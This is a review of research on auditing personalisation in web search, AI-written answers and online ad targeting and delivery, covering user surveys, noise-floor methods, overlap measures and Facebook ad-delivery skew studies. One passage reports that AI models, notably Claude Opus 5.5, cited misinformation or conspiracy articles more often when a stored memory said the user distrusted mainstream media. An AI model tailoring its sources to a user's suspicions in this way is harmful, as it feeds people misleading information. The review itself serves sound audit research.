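Workers who chose the real page and those who chose the altered page most often gave the same reason, that it had "more results on the same topic", even though the researchers had designed the altered page to be more varied. Of the standard reasons given for choosing the altered page, about 41% were that it had more on the same topic and 29% that it had more variety.

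Han and colleagues suggest that the new results may have been too similar to the old ones to make the page look more varied, or that workers may have had their own ideas of what counts as the same topic. Most workers did not describe the change the researchers had made. Only about one in ten of the standard answers was "I did not notice any differences", so many people who thought they saw a difference may have been wrong about what it was.

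The preference for Bing's own page is hard to interpret because the replacements came from further down the rankings. Workers may have disliked them for being less relevant rather than for adding variety. The statistical tests also treated the 2,134 responses as independent, although each worker gave about 19. This makes the small overall preference look more certain than it is.

### Reactions to an ad that someone else received

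Researchers have the most control when they invent the whole situation. In the master's thesis *Reactions Regarding Online Discrimination and Ad Profiles*, Plane (2017) described a job ad that reached some racial groups more than others and asked people what they thought of it. After two pilot surveys, 924 people took part in the main study, 534 from Mechanical Turk and 390 from the panel company Survey Sampling International.

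In the scenario, a technology firm called Systemy wants to hire people, and an advertising network called Bezo Media places its job ad on a local news site. The ad appears more often to people of one race. Each respondent read one of 24 versions, which differed in four ways:

- whether white, Black or Asian people saw the ad more often
- whether the targeting used people's race or their browsing history
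- whether a human or an algorithm made the decision
- whether the decision was made at Systemy or at Bezo Media

Respondents rated the situation on a four-point scale from "not a problem" to "a serious problem". The explanation of what data the targeting used affected their ratings most. When the targeting used race directly, the median answer was "moderate problem". When it used browsing history, for instance because Asian people visited technology job sites more often, the median was "minor problem". The odds of a more severe rating were about half as high for browsing history as for race, even though people of one race saw the job ad more often in both cases.

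Participants therefore found browsing history a more acceptable explanation, but Plane reports that 43% were moderately or very concerned even when the discrimination came from behavioural targeting. Participants also saw less of a problem when the ad favoured Black or Asian people than when it favoured white people.

The median rating was "minor problem" whether a human or an algorithm had made the decision. In the published version of the research, *Exploring User Perceptions of Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (2017), Plane, Redmiles and colleagues warn companies that pointing out that the ad system is algorithmic may not ease public concern.

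The scenarios gave respondents information they would almost never have in real life. A job seeker who doesn't get Systemy's ad can't know that it exists, or that people of another race are seeing it more often. The ratings measure how people judge this kind of discrimination once someone has explained it to them, but not whether they would suspect it themselves.

Respondents were also judging an ad aimed at other people. For the second part of her thesis, Plane interviewed people while they looked at the interests Google and Facebook had inferred about them. Of these participants, 64% said inaccurate inferences made them more uncomfortable than accurate ones. The Systemy scenario could not have produced this reaction, because it contained no inferences about the respondent.

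People are also poor at predicting how they and others will behave. Hanson and colleagues cite an experiment in which far more people agreed to unlock their phones for researchers than others had predicted. In their own study, they expected the SUPEReats ad to make people share less, and many people would probably have predicted the same if the researchers had only described the ad to them. The people who received it were often alarmed, but still answered nearly all the questions.

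## Technical audits of web search

Researchers audit a search engine by comparing a user's results page with a second one. They usually get the second page by running the same query at the same moment from another account or browser.

### Real accounts beside fresh ones

Many later audits build on *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* by Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), who collected their data in autumn 2012 and spring 2013. They recruited 300 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, 200 with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts, and paid each $2.

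The workers set their browsers to send traffic through the researchers' proxy, a server that forwards requests and can record the replies. They then opened a web page that ran 80 searches automatically. For each query, the proxy started two more browsers, each logged in to a new account with almost no history, and ran the same query in both. Each search therefore produced three results pages, one from the worker and two from the new accounts, which served as controls.

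To rule out differences unrelated to the worker, the researchers took several precautions:

- All three browsers searched at the same moment, and the proxy sent every query to the same server address. This removed differences caused by index updates and data centres.
- The researchers left at least 11 minutes between queries, because Google briefly took account of the previous search. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", Google included results about the chain in Hawaii. In their tests, this carry-over disappeared after 10 minutes.
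- They set up the two fresh accounts identically. Any difference between those accounts' pages had to be noise, for example from an A/B test.

### Subtracting the noise floor

The noise floor is how much the results differ between two identically configured accounts that run the same query at the same time. Researchers measure personalisation by subtracting the noise floor from the difference between a user's results page and a control page.

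Suppose ten pages contain 100 links in total. The two controls show different links in 10 of the 100 positions, and the worker's pages differ from a control's in 22. The noise floor is 10%, so the measured personalisation is 22 − 10 = 12 percentage points. Without the second control, a researcher would have reported 22% personalisation.

On Google, the workers' results differed from the controls 11.7 percentage points more often than the controls differed from each other. On Bing, the gap was 15.8 points. These figures are averages over all positions on the page, and the top results varied less than lower ones.

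The 11.7 points measure differences at each position on the page, not the share of links that Google picked for the user. If Google inserts a local shop in third place, every link below it moves down one, so positions three to ten all count as different even though the two pages still share nine of their ten links.

Hannák and colleagues examined the most personalised Google results by hand and found that most of the differences came from location. Shops such as Gap and Home Depot were among the most personalised queries, while "what is gout" and "what is lupus" were among the least. Google showed workers their local branches even though every search came from the proxy's IP address, so it must have learned their locations some other way, perhaps from their accounts. The study would have measured much less personalisation under Google's narrower definition, which excludes location.

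Later researchers have kept the distinction between personalisation and noise. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, call noise "randomization". They describe automated browsers that start their searches on eight search engines at the same moment and erase their history after each search. Several machines run under identical conditions to capture variation that the researchers can't explain.

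### Two ways to compare a pair of pages

Comparing pages position by position does not distinguish new links from reordered ones. For their later tests, Hannák and colleagues used two measures that separate these changes.

The Jaccard index is the number of links that two pages share, divided by the number of distinct links across both pages. It runs from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (the same links, in any order). Kendall's tau measures how similarly the two pages order their links. It is the number of pairs of links that appear in the same order on both pages, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order).

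Take two pages with five links each, *a b c d e* and *a c b d f*.

- The pages share four links (*a*, *b*, *c* and *d*) and contain six different links between them. The Jaccard index is 4/6, or about 0.67.
- For tau, ignore *e* and *f*, which each appear on only one page. The four shared links form six pairs. Five pairs are in the same order on both pages, and one pair, *b* and *c*, is in the opposite order. Tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 4/6, again about 0.67.

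The two scores match here by coincidence. If the second page had been *a b c d f*, tau would have been 1 and the Jaccard index would still have been 4/6.

### What triggered the differences

The workers' accounts could show that real people got different pages but not why, because the researchers didn't know what Google or Bing held about each person. To find the causes, they created synthetic accounts that differed in one respect at a time, plus a duplicate to measure how much results varied between identical accounts. Each account ran 120 queries a day for 30 days.

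| What varied | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| **Login and cookies** | Same links, different order | Different links and order |
| **Location of the internet address** | Different links and order (average Jaccard index 0.91) | Different links and order (average Jaccard index 0.87) |
| **Browser and operating system** | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| **Age and gender in the profile** | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
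| **Past searches and clicks** | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| **Websites visited** | No measurable effect | Not tested |

Even the location effect was modest. Two ten-link pages that share nine links have a Jaccard index of 9/11, or 0.82, so an average of 0.91 means that roughly one link was replaced on every second page. Logging in to Google moved about two links per page, relative to the results in a browser that cleared its cookies.

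In the tests that varied login or location, Google's top link differed from the control's on 5% of pages, and the seventh link differed on 33%. Both figures include noise. When a new link reached the top, it had usually moved up from second place.

It was surprising that past behaviour had no effect, because Google had said for years that it used people's searches and clicks. In the simplest test, the researchers assigned each of ten accounts a well-known news site. Each account ran news searches 24 times a day and clicked its assigned site whenever the site appeared in the top ten. After a month, the sites ranked no higher, on average, than they did for an account that had clicked nothing.

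Hannák and colleagues suggest that a user's history may have affected results only during the few minutes of carry-over. They also say that their method can detect personalisation but can't rule it out. Google may have needed more than a month of scripted clicks before changing any results.

### The unencrypted searches

The Google figure of 11.7 points could be too low. Google's encrypted site rejected connections that came through a proxy, so the workers had to use the unencrypted version, while the control accounts used the encrypted one. The unencrypted pages carried a notice that some types of personalisation were off. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound.

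The mismatch could also make the figure too high, because the workers and the controls were using slightly different versions of Google. To check, the researchers ran the 120 queries for a week in three browsers with no history. Results from two encrypted browsers had an average Jaccard index of 0.998 and a tau of 0.88. For an encrypted browser and an unencrypted one, the scores were 0.95 and 0.79.

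They concluded that noise caused more variation than encryption did. This holds for the order of the links, but noise had almost no effect on which links appeared, while the switch to unencrypted search made a small but consistent difference. Because the check used empty browsers, it can't show how much personalisation the real users were missing.

### How far apart two searchers have to be

In 2015, members of the same team studied location in more detail in *Location, Location, Location*. Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues gave the mobile version of Google false GPS coordinates for 59 places: the centres of 22 US states, 22 Ohio counties and 15 voting districts, about a mile apart on average, in a single Ohio county. They ran 240 queries with these coordinates, sending each twice at the same moment to measure noise.

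For the 33 local queries, such as "bank" and "hospital", between 18% and 34% of the results varied with location after subtracting noise, and the differences grew with distance. Embedded maps accounted for about a quarter or less of this variation, and most of the changes were in ordinary links.

For 87 controversial topics and 120 politicians' names, the differences were barely above the noise floor. The exceptions among politicians were common names such as "Bill Johnson", which people in other places probably shared. The researchers also tested 25 characteristics of voting districts, including income and ethnic make-up, and found no pattern of similar districts getting similar pages.

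Local queries were also the noisiest. Two browsers running the same search from the same place at the same time often got substantially different pages. General terms like "school" produced more noise than brand names like "Starbucks". Two people comparing their phones side by side could therefore see a real difference and wrongly attribute it to their search histories.

### Political searches in people's own browsers

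For *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) ran searches inside participants' browsers instead of using a proxy. They recruited 187 people in the United States through the crowdwork platforms Prolific and CrowdFlower in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that ran the same queries in a normal window and an incognito window. The incognito window served as the control because it didn't use the person's cookies or login.

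The extension started with 21 queries, such as "Donald Trump" and "Russia", and added the searches that Google suggested for each. It collected pairs of pages for 15,337 queries in total. The researchers compared the pages in each pair using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to differences near the top of the page, where people click most. They converted the result into a personalisation score from 0, for identical pages, to 1.

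The paper describes personalisation as "relatively low". Personalisation scores were 19.3% higher in relative terms for people logged in to Google than for people who weren't, but both scores were low. Scores didn't differ significantly by political party. They were 37.6% higher on the day after the inauguration than on the last day of the study, so an audit's date can affect its result considerably.

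The design has two weaknesses, one that could understate personalisation and one that could overstate it. Both windows ran on the same computer with the same internet address, so most changes due to location would have appeared in both and cancelled out. The extension also opened only one incognito window, which left no measure of random variation to subtract, so some of the measured difference may be chance. The second problem affects the comparison between logged-in and logged-out people less, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

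### Donated results from a German election

Data donation can show how much personalisation there could be, even without control accounts. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) analysed Google results from more than 1,500 volunteers in the five weeks before Germany's federal election of September 2017. Six state media authorities commissioned the project, and the news site Spiegel Online helped publicise it. A browser plug-in searched for the names of 16 parties and politicians every four hours while the volunteer's browser was open.

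The researchers compared the volunteers' pages and counted every link that two people did not share as possible personalisation. Since some of those differences came from location and noise, the count is an upper limit on average personalisation for these searches. For politicians, the limit was fewer than two links out of about ten. For parties, it was around four, and it was highest for the CSU, which stands only in Bavaria. The limits were lower when the researchers compared only people in Berlin.

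The same data look much more personalised when the results are compared position by position. Towards the bottom of the page, pairs of volunteers saw different links in the same position about 70% of the time in searches for politicians and more than 80% of the time in searches for parties. Most of the links were the same and in nearly the same order, but a single extra link near the top had shifted the rest to different positions. Anyone comparing percentages from two audits needs to know which measure each one used.

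The participants were volunteers, and many probably heard about the project from Spiegel Online, so they may not have resembled German voters in general. The researchers also left out the boxes of top news stories because only some pages had them. They had to discard about a third of the donated links because an early version of the plug-in gave all its Firefox users the same ID. The automated searches were visible in Google's public statistics, where interest in two of the less famous politicians rose during the project.

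### DuckDuckGo's accusation and Google's reply

In 2018 DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google by promising not to track its users, published a much less favourable study, *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"*. It describes the filter bubble as "the manipulation of your search results based on your personal data". According to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating 'filter bubble'*, 87 US adults searched for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at the same time on 24 June, first in private browsing mode and then normally. Most got results that nobody else got, even when they were logged out and in private mode.

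DuckDuckGo concluded that private browsing offered almost no protection from the filter bubble. But in private mode, Google does not receive the cookies and login it would normally use to recognise someone. If results differ just as much without them, personal history is probably not the main cause, unless Google was identifying people in some other way. Location, device and random variation are simpler explanations. Some participants used phones and others used computers. Each person searched only once in each mode, so the study could not measure how much results vary when the same search is repeated under the same conditions.

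Google's Danny Sullivan replied that people had come to believe a myth about personalised search. "Results can differ, but usually for non-personalized reasons," he wrote, listing location, language, platform and time. The dispute was therefore partly about what counts as personalisation. Both companies also had a financial interest in it, since DuckDuckGo attracts users who worry about tracking and Google wants people to trust its results.

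The audits from 2012 to 2017 fit Google's account better. They found mostly small differences between users' results, and location was the clearest cause.

### Automated voters in 2020

A later study, *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2021), found that browsing history did matter. It ran 150 automated users from October 2020 to February 2021. A third had Democratic browsing habits, a third Republican and a third non-partisan. The study placed two of each kind in each of 25 US cities, using home internet addresses there. Each user had a distinctive browser set-up and regularly visited its own set of websites. None logged in to a Google account. Every day, all of them ran the same election-related searches.

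The average Jaccard index between two users was 0.58, or about six shared websites out of eight. This suggests far more variation than in earlier audits, but the main text reports no noise floor from duplicate users, and the searches weren't all simultaneous. Some of the variation may therefore have come from chance or breaking news.

The stronger result is that the more often a user had visited their favourite sites, the more of those sites appeared on the user's results pages. Random noise would not produce that pattern. The effect was even larger in the top stories, which the German researchers had left out.

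The users' politics made no difference to the political slant of their results. Most of the partisan sites they visited were too obscure to reach Google's first page, so popular sites nearer the centre benefited instead. But users in Democratic cities got more liberal results than users in Republican cities, mainly because Google showed them local news sites.

Google may have changed since 2013, when Hannák and colleagues found no effect of browsing history. The 2020 users also built up their histories for longer, during an unusually busy period for political news. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these explains the contrast. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, calls the research on political personalisation mixed. Some earlier studies found no significant effect of users' politics, while newer ones suggest an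 influence, especially on top news results.

### AI-written answers

The earlier finding that personalisation is limited still seems to hold for the effect of location on Google's AI Overviews, but there is much less reason to rely on it for AI systems that remember their users.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared results for 528 queries about pregnancy and baby care across five US cities in September 2024. An AI Overview appeared for 91% to 93% of queries in each city, and a closer check of 100 queries found no significant differences in content. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found a similarly small effect in newer data, with a change of location lowering the similarity of sources by only 0.01 to 0.02 for both ordinary Google results and AI Overviews. Switching from a computer to a phone had a larger effect.

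Noise is a bigger problem in AI search than it was for ranked links. The same 2026 study found that AI search tools retrieved less consistent sources than ordinary Google when researchers repeated a query. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on the discussion site Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, even when the answers used similar language. With so much variation, one duplicate search gives a poor estimate of the noise floor. The paper recommends repeating queries and reporting how much the sources overlap.

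The amount of noise depends on the topic and on what researchers measure. In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026), which covered 12 countries, repeated health queries within a country often produced identical answers, and any differences were minor. Health was also among the least personalised topics in the audit by Hannák and colleagues. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked only whether an overview appeared when the same query came up again on a later day. The outcome was the same in about 96% of 17,867 comparisons, but an overview can appear both times with different content.

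None of these comparisons tested whether a user's account or history changed the answer. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested something similar by giving AI models a single remembered sentence about the user. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Hagar ran each combination of model, question and memory ten times and compared every answer with one produced without a memory.

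The effects were large when the memory was relevant:

- If the memory said that the user liked to read a particular publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often.
- If it said that the user was a Republican, the first three citations moved to the right. The shift was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. A memory that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect in the other direction, which was not statistically significant.
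- If it said that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, the models cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory 6.3 points more often. One Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for most of this, going from 24% of answers to 54%. The OpenAI models never cited such an article.

The control, a memory that the user kept a houseplant, had no detectable effect on the citations. This shows that adding just any sentence was not enough to change them.

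Hagar contrasts these results with the limited personalisation in older search audits. The two are not directly comparable, because Hagar used open research software instead of a commercial product. In a commercial product, the company decides what to store and when to use it, and the search results may also change. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) notes that AI search engines write their own search queries, which gives a user's location a second way to affect the answer. Other information the system has about the user could affect the answer in the same way.

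The experiment shows that models can personalise heavily from very little information, but not how often Google's or OpenAI's products do so. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that a personalised generative AI system has no single stable behaviour to audit, because its possible answers change with each user.

Researchers are adapting both older methods to this problem. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes replacing rule-based scripts with synthetic users run by AI, each with a detailed persona. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), researchers asked people to paste set prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and invited ChatGPT users to share what the chatbot had stored about them. Hannák and colleagues had no such record for their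 Mechanical Turk workers, so they could not trace a difference on a worker's page to a particular fact about that person.

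## Technical audits of ad targeting and delivery

Ads vary more than search results between identical browsers, because the auction for each ad space depends on which advertisers are bidding, how much budget they have left and whether the person has just seen an ad from the same company. Test browsers can also affect each other, because an ad shown in one browser uses up money the advertiser could have spent showing ads in another.

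Auditors usually don't know whom the advertiser wanted to reach either. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, counted 614 ready-made attributes, such as being a new parent, that Facebook offered US advertisers from its own data. Facebook offered about 500 more from outside sources, mostly data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Advertisers could also upload customers' email addresses or phone numbers and have Facebook find those people.

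Even an auditor who knew the advertiser's criteria would still have to separate targeting from delivery. A job ad might reach mostly men because the employer asked for men, because the platform predicted that men would click, or because other advertisers outbid the employer for women. The ad looks the same on the screen in all three cases.

### Personas with a single interest

*I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me* (Carrascosa, Mikians and colleagues, 2015) used 51 synthetic browsing profiles, or "personas", each with one interest, such as cooking or swimming pools. Each persona repeatedly visited at least ten sites about its topic, with visits to five weather sites in between. The researchers collected ads only from the weather sites, because an ad for swimming pools is unlikely to be contextual there.

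They then removed three kinds of ad that browsing interests probably didn't explain:

- retargeted ads, which led to a site the persona had already visited
- contextual and untargeted ads, which also appeared in a browser that deleted its cookies after every page
- ads probably chosen by location or demographics, which also reached personas with unrelated interests

A remaining ad counted as behavioural if the website behind it shared a topic with the persona's own sites. By this measure, between 26% and 63% of ads were behavioural for half of the personas.

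These percentages are averages over several versions of the analysis, some of which removed many more ads than others, so they aren't shares of all the ads a persona saw. For the swimming-pool persona, 17% of ads counted as behavioural when the researchers removed only retargeted ads, and 97% did after they applied all three filters. The share rose because the filters removed most of the non-matching ads.

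One campaign can also dominate a persona's results. The swimming-pool persona got 1,195 ads that led to the same site, while the next most common site had 106. Personas tended to get more behavioural ads when advertisers paid more for clicks on the persona's topic, with a correlation of about 0.4. Turning on Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks sites not to track the user, made no noticeable difference.

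The researchers also built 21 personas around sensitive topics such as HIV, religion and politics. For half of these personas, between 10% and 40% of the ads were behavioural, although according to the paper it is illegal in Europe to track people on such topics.

To check the software, two people judged the 300 to 400 sites behind the ads for each of a few personas, and a third person settled disagreements. The software was at least 94% accurate when measured against their judgments. But the judges, like the software, were deciding whether an ad seemed related to the persona's interest, and they had no more access to the ground truth than it did.

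### Random assignment with AdFisher

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) used random assignment to get firmer evidence of causation. Its tool, AdFisher, started fresh browsers in blocks of ten and randomly gave half of each block a different history or setting. Most experiments used 100 blocks, or 1,000 browsers.

AdFisher analysed the results with a permutation test, which calculates how often randomly shuffled group labels would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Suppose that in one block of ten browsers, an ad appears only in the five set to "male". There are 252 ways to choose five browsers from ten, so random labels would match this pattern about 0.4% of the time. The test doesn't assume that the browsers are independent, which they may not be when their ads are paid for from the same advertisers' budgets.

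In May 2014, the researchers set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to male in half the browsers and female in the other half. All the browsers visited 100 job sites and then collected ads from the Times of India. A machine-learning program trained on the ads from 900 browsers predicted the gender setting of the other 100 with 93% accuracy. The most predictive ads were for a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000. These appeared 1,852 times in the "male" browsers and 318 times in the "female" ones.

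This was the only one of five gender experiments with a statistically significant result. When the researchers repeated it in July, the coaching ads appeared 48 times, all to "male" browsers, which was too few to establish a difference. We can infer little about job ads in general from the May result, though it is strong evidence of what happened in one campaign.

A result about addiction held up better. The researchers had 500 browsers visit websites about substance abuse, while another 500 did nothing. Ads for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed then appeared 3,309 times in the first group and never in the second. Three repeats, including one that collected ads from the Guardian, also found significant differences. The first group had visited Watershed's website, so this may have been retargeting.

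Google's Ad Settings page was supposed to show users what interests Google had inferred about them, but it listed none for any of the 500 browsers that had visited the addiction sites. A user who suspected that the rehab ads came from their browsing would have found nothing on the page to confirm it.

Changing the settings had some effect. Browsers that removed an interest in online dating got fewer dating ads than browsers that kept it, though similar tests with weight loss were inconclusive.

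### Ad blockers and the ads that get through

Bertmar, Gerhardsen and colleagues used more detailed synthetic profiles in *Who's Most Targeted and Does My New Adblocker Really Help*. Their six personas included an 18-year-old who liked horses and a divorced history teacher who liked cooking and travel. For 21 days in April and May 2021, 51 virtual machines searched Google and browsed the web as these personas, some with ad blockers or other privacy extensions. The researchers identified ads in screenshots by hand and labelled an ad personalised if it matched the persona's interests or private life, such as having children.

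The extensions cut the number of ads by 87% on average, but with three of the four, a larger share of the remaining ads was personalised. The last column below is the product of the first two.

| Extension | Ads per session | Share personalised | Personalised ads per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 39.1 | 40.4% | 15.8 |
| **AdBlock** | 7.7 | 64.9% | 5.0 |
| **AdBlock Plus** | 6.1 | 52.7% | 3.2 |
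| **Ghostery** | 4.6 | 77.8% | 3.5 |
| **CatBlock** | 1.7 | 13.1% | 0.2 |

An AdBlock user would get about a third as many personalised ads as before, but most of the ads they still saw would match their interests. Bertmar and colleagues suggest that this could be why some people feel more targeted after turning on an ad blocker. This is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't ask any real users how they felt.

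It isn't clear why personalised ads got through more often. AdBlock and AdBlock Plus let through ads from approved advertisers, and the researchers suggest that companies selling targeted ads may be more likely to be approved because they can pay more. Blocking ads also didn't stop data collection. Google kept adding interests to the profiles of logged-in personas while the extensions were running.

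The personas spent much of their time on sites about their own interests, so some of the matching ads may have been contextual. Carrascosa and colleagues had used weather sites to avoid this problem. The six personas also differed in too many ways for the study to isolate the effect of any one trait. About 70% of the ads shown to a 33-year-old hairdresser interested in hair and fashion were personalised, compared with under 20% for a 68-year-old retiree interested in birds, baking and crosswords. The paper reports this as a difference between age groups, but it may be because fashion companies buy more ads than birdwatching companies.

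### Counting who else saw the ad

Both persona studies looked for ads that matched a known interest. This method misses targeted ads with no obvious connection to the interest behind them, as when a political campaign targets fans of a television series. *Beyond content analysis* (Iordanou, Soriente and colleagues, 2019) describes eyeWnder, a browser extension that counts where an ad appears without analysing the ad's content.

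An ad has to pass two tests before eyeWnder classifies it as targeted for a particular user:

- It has followed the user, meaning that they saw it on more different websites than their average ad.
- Few other people have seen it, meaning that it reached fewer eyeWnder users than the average ad.

Suppose a woman sees a shoe ad on six websites in a week, while the average ad she sees appears on two. Only three other eyeWnder users saw the shoe ad, while the average ad reached ten users. The shoe ad passes both tests for targeting. A detergent ad that also appeared on six of her websites but reached 80 users fails the second test and is probably part of a large general campaign.

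The counts cover seven days, and eyeWnder gives no result for users who have visited fewer than four websites with ads. To protect privacy, each user's extension adds random numbers to its report. These cancel out when the server adds up all the reports, so the server can count how many people saw an ad without identifying them.

In simulations, an ad had to appear to a user six or seven times before eyeWnder caught at least 70% of targeted ads. It wrongly flagged no more than 2% of untargeted ones. The researchers had set it up to avoid false accusations, because they wanted people to be able to report illegal targeting.

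A test on real ads was harder because nobody could supply the ground truth. The researchers paid 100 people on the crowdwork platform FigureEight to use the extension for three weeks, and collected 6,743 ads. They checked eyeWnder's classifications in stages:

1. A crawler, an automated browser with no history, visited the same websites. If it got the same ad, the researchers treated the ad as untargeted.
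2. If the crawler didn't get the ad, they checked whether its topic matched the user's browsing. A match counted as evidence of targeting.
3. If there was no match, they used the user's own label, if there was one. They had asked users to mark ads as targeted or not, but users marked only some of them.

This left 4,367 ads unresolved, about two-thirds of the total. eyeWnder had classified 4,219 of these as untargeted, and the researchers inspected a random sample of 200 of them by hand. It had classified the other 148 as targeted. For those, the researchers tried to trigger retargeting by visiting the advertiser's site and then returning to pages where the ad had appeared. If that failed, they looked for statistical links between the ad's topic and the user's interests.

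The researchers concluded that eyeWnder was probably right about 78% of the ads it called targeted and 87% of those it called untargeted. Support for the 78% came mostly from the retargeting tests and the statistical links, and support for the 87% came mostly from the inspected sample, so users' labels played only a small part in the validation.

Some of the evidence for hidden targeting is weak. The apparent cases included seafood ads shown to people interested in beauty and fitness, and fried-chicken ads shown to people interested in computers. Comparing so many pairs of topics will produce some links by chance.

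Users also marked as targeted 91 ads that eyeWnder had classified as untargeted. The researchers counted these as probable mistakes by eyeWnder, without independent evidence that the users were right. The 87% figure therefore can't measure how well people recognise targeting, because it is partly based on the assumption that they can.

### Buying ads to see who gets them

Researchers who place their own ads know exactly whom the ads targeted, which removes one of the main unknowns. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads, then used Facebook's reports to advertisers to see who received them.

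"Discrimination through Optimization" (2019) found that an advertiser's budget could change who saw its ads on Facebook. Identical ads with the same targeting reached audiences that were over 55% men on the smallest budgets, which started at $1 a day, and under 45% men on the largest. The likely reason is that other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of those auctions.

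The ad's content mattered much more. With the same budget and no targeting by gender, the audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% men on average, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% women. The picture caused most of the difference. When the ads had only a web link and a blank image, their audiences were 48% and 40% men, respectively.

To test whether Facebook was reacting to who clicked or judging the picture before anyone responded, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but Facebook's software could still read the image data. When the ads were open to all US adults, those with invisible "male" pictures reached audiences that were about 60% men, compared with about 45% for those with invisible "female" pictures. The ads looked identical to viewers, so viewers couldn't have caused this gap, and Facebook must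 have been analysing the pictures automatically.

The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job, with links to real listings. All the ads ran at the same time with the same budget and the same eligible audience, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. About 90% of the people who saw the ads for lumber jobs were men, and 85% of those who saw the ads for supermarket cashiers were women.

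Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, but it does report their region. North Carolina's public voter records list race, so the researchers built an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They could then infer race from region. The audience reached was 72% white for the lumber ads and 75% Black for the taxi driver ads.

A person who received one of these ads could not have noticed the skew, as in Plane's invented Systemy scenario. A woman who saw the cashier ad might correctly say that it didn't feel personal, since nothing in it referred to her. The skew exists only across thousands of people, so neither her memory nor a full recording of her screen would reveal it.

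The percentages describe a particular set of ads on Facebook in 2019, and Ali and colleagues don't claim that all job ads are delivered this way. That year Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. The experiment suggests that this change alone wouldn't make delivery even, since these ads were delivered unevenly without any gender targeting.

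*Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) cites later audits that also found unequal delivery of job and housing ads, and a 2024 audit that found it for education ads. The paper also reports that Facebook's owner, Meta, now tries to reduce skew in housing and job ads, after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. The 2019 figures may therefore no longer hold for those two categories.

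### Checking Facebook's explanations

Facebook users can click "Why am I seeing this?" on an ad to get an explanation from the company. To test these explanations, Andreou and colleagues, in the 2018 study, asked 35 colleagues, relatives and other contacts to install a browser extension that recorded their Facebook ads and the explanations. They then targeted these people with 135 ad campaigns, 96 of which reached at least one of them.

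In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people by two or three attributes at once, but Facebook's explanations never mentioned more than one. When the attributes were of the same type, the explanation always mentioned the most common one. For example, if an advertiser targeted people interested in both video games and photography, the explanation mentioned only video games, the more common interest. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by adding a very common one, such as using Facebook on a mobile phone.

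Some explanations also included criteria that the researchers hadn't used. They specified no location in 65 campaigns, but Facebook suggested in every explanation that the advertiser might be trying to reach people near the user's current location. It introduced this part with "There may be other reasons", so the researchers call it misleading rather than false.

The study had only 35 volunteers, but one incomplete explanation is enough to show that Facebook's explanations aren't always complete. A sample that small can't show how often users see an incomplete one.

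Facebook's explanations also covered only the advertiser's choices. Even a complete list of the targeting criteria wouldn't have explained why a man got the lumber ad and an equally eligible woman didn't. Meta has since added a section on user activity that influenced delivery, but many explanations were still vague in 2024. Castleman and Korolova found that 67% of ads for local businesses and services came with only general criteria, such as being an adult in the United States.

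### Asking Meta for fewer ads on a topic

Meta's "See less" control lets users pick ad topics they would rather avoid. Meta promises on its help page that "you won't get as many ads about that topic". Castleman and Korolova tested this in early 2024 with 201 Facebook users recruited through Prolific. They assigned each participant either parenting or body weight control, and randomly chose about half of the participants to press "See less" for their assigned topic.

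Participants submitted up to 22 ads each over three rounds about a week apart. The table shows the average share of ads related to the assigned topic, counting loosely related ads as half.

| Topic and group | Before | A week after "See less" |
|---|---|---|
| **Parenting, did not press it** | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| **Parenting, pressed it** | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| **Weight control, did not press it** | 2.9% | 16.1% |
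| **Weight control, pressed it** | 3.8% | 11.4% |

The study itself probably contributed a lot to the increases, because the researchers asked participants who had seen no ads on their topic to visit websites such as Pampers or WeightWatchers, which report visits to Meta.

The differences between people who pressed "See less" and people who didn't were not statistically significant for either topic (p = 0.23 for parenting and 0.13 for weight control). Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. People who pressed it did somewhat better on both topics, and each person supplied only seven or eight ads per round, so a single ad could move their score by about 14 points. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it does show that pressing the button didn't make the ads go away.

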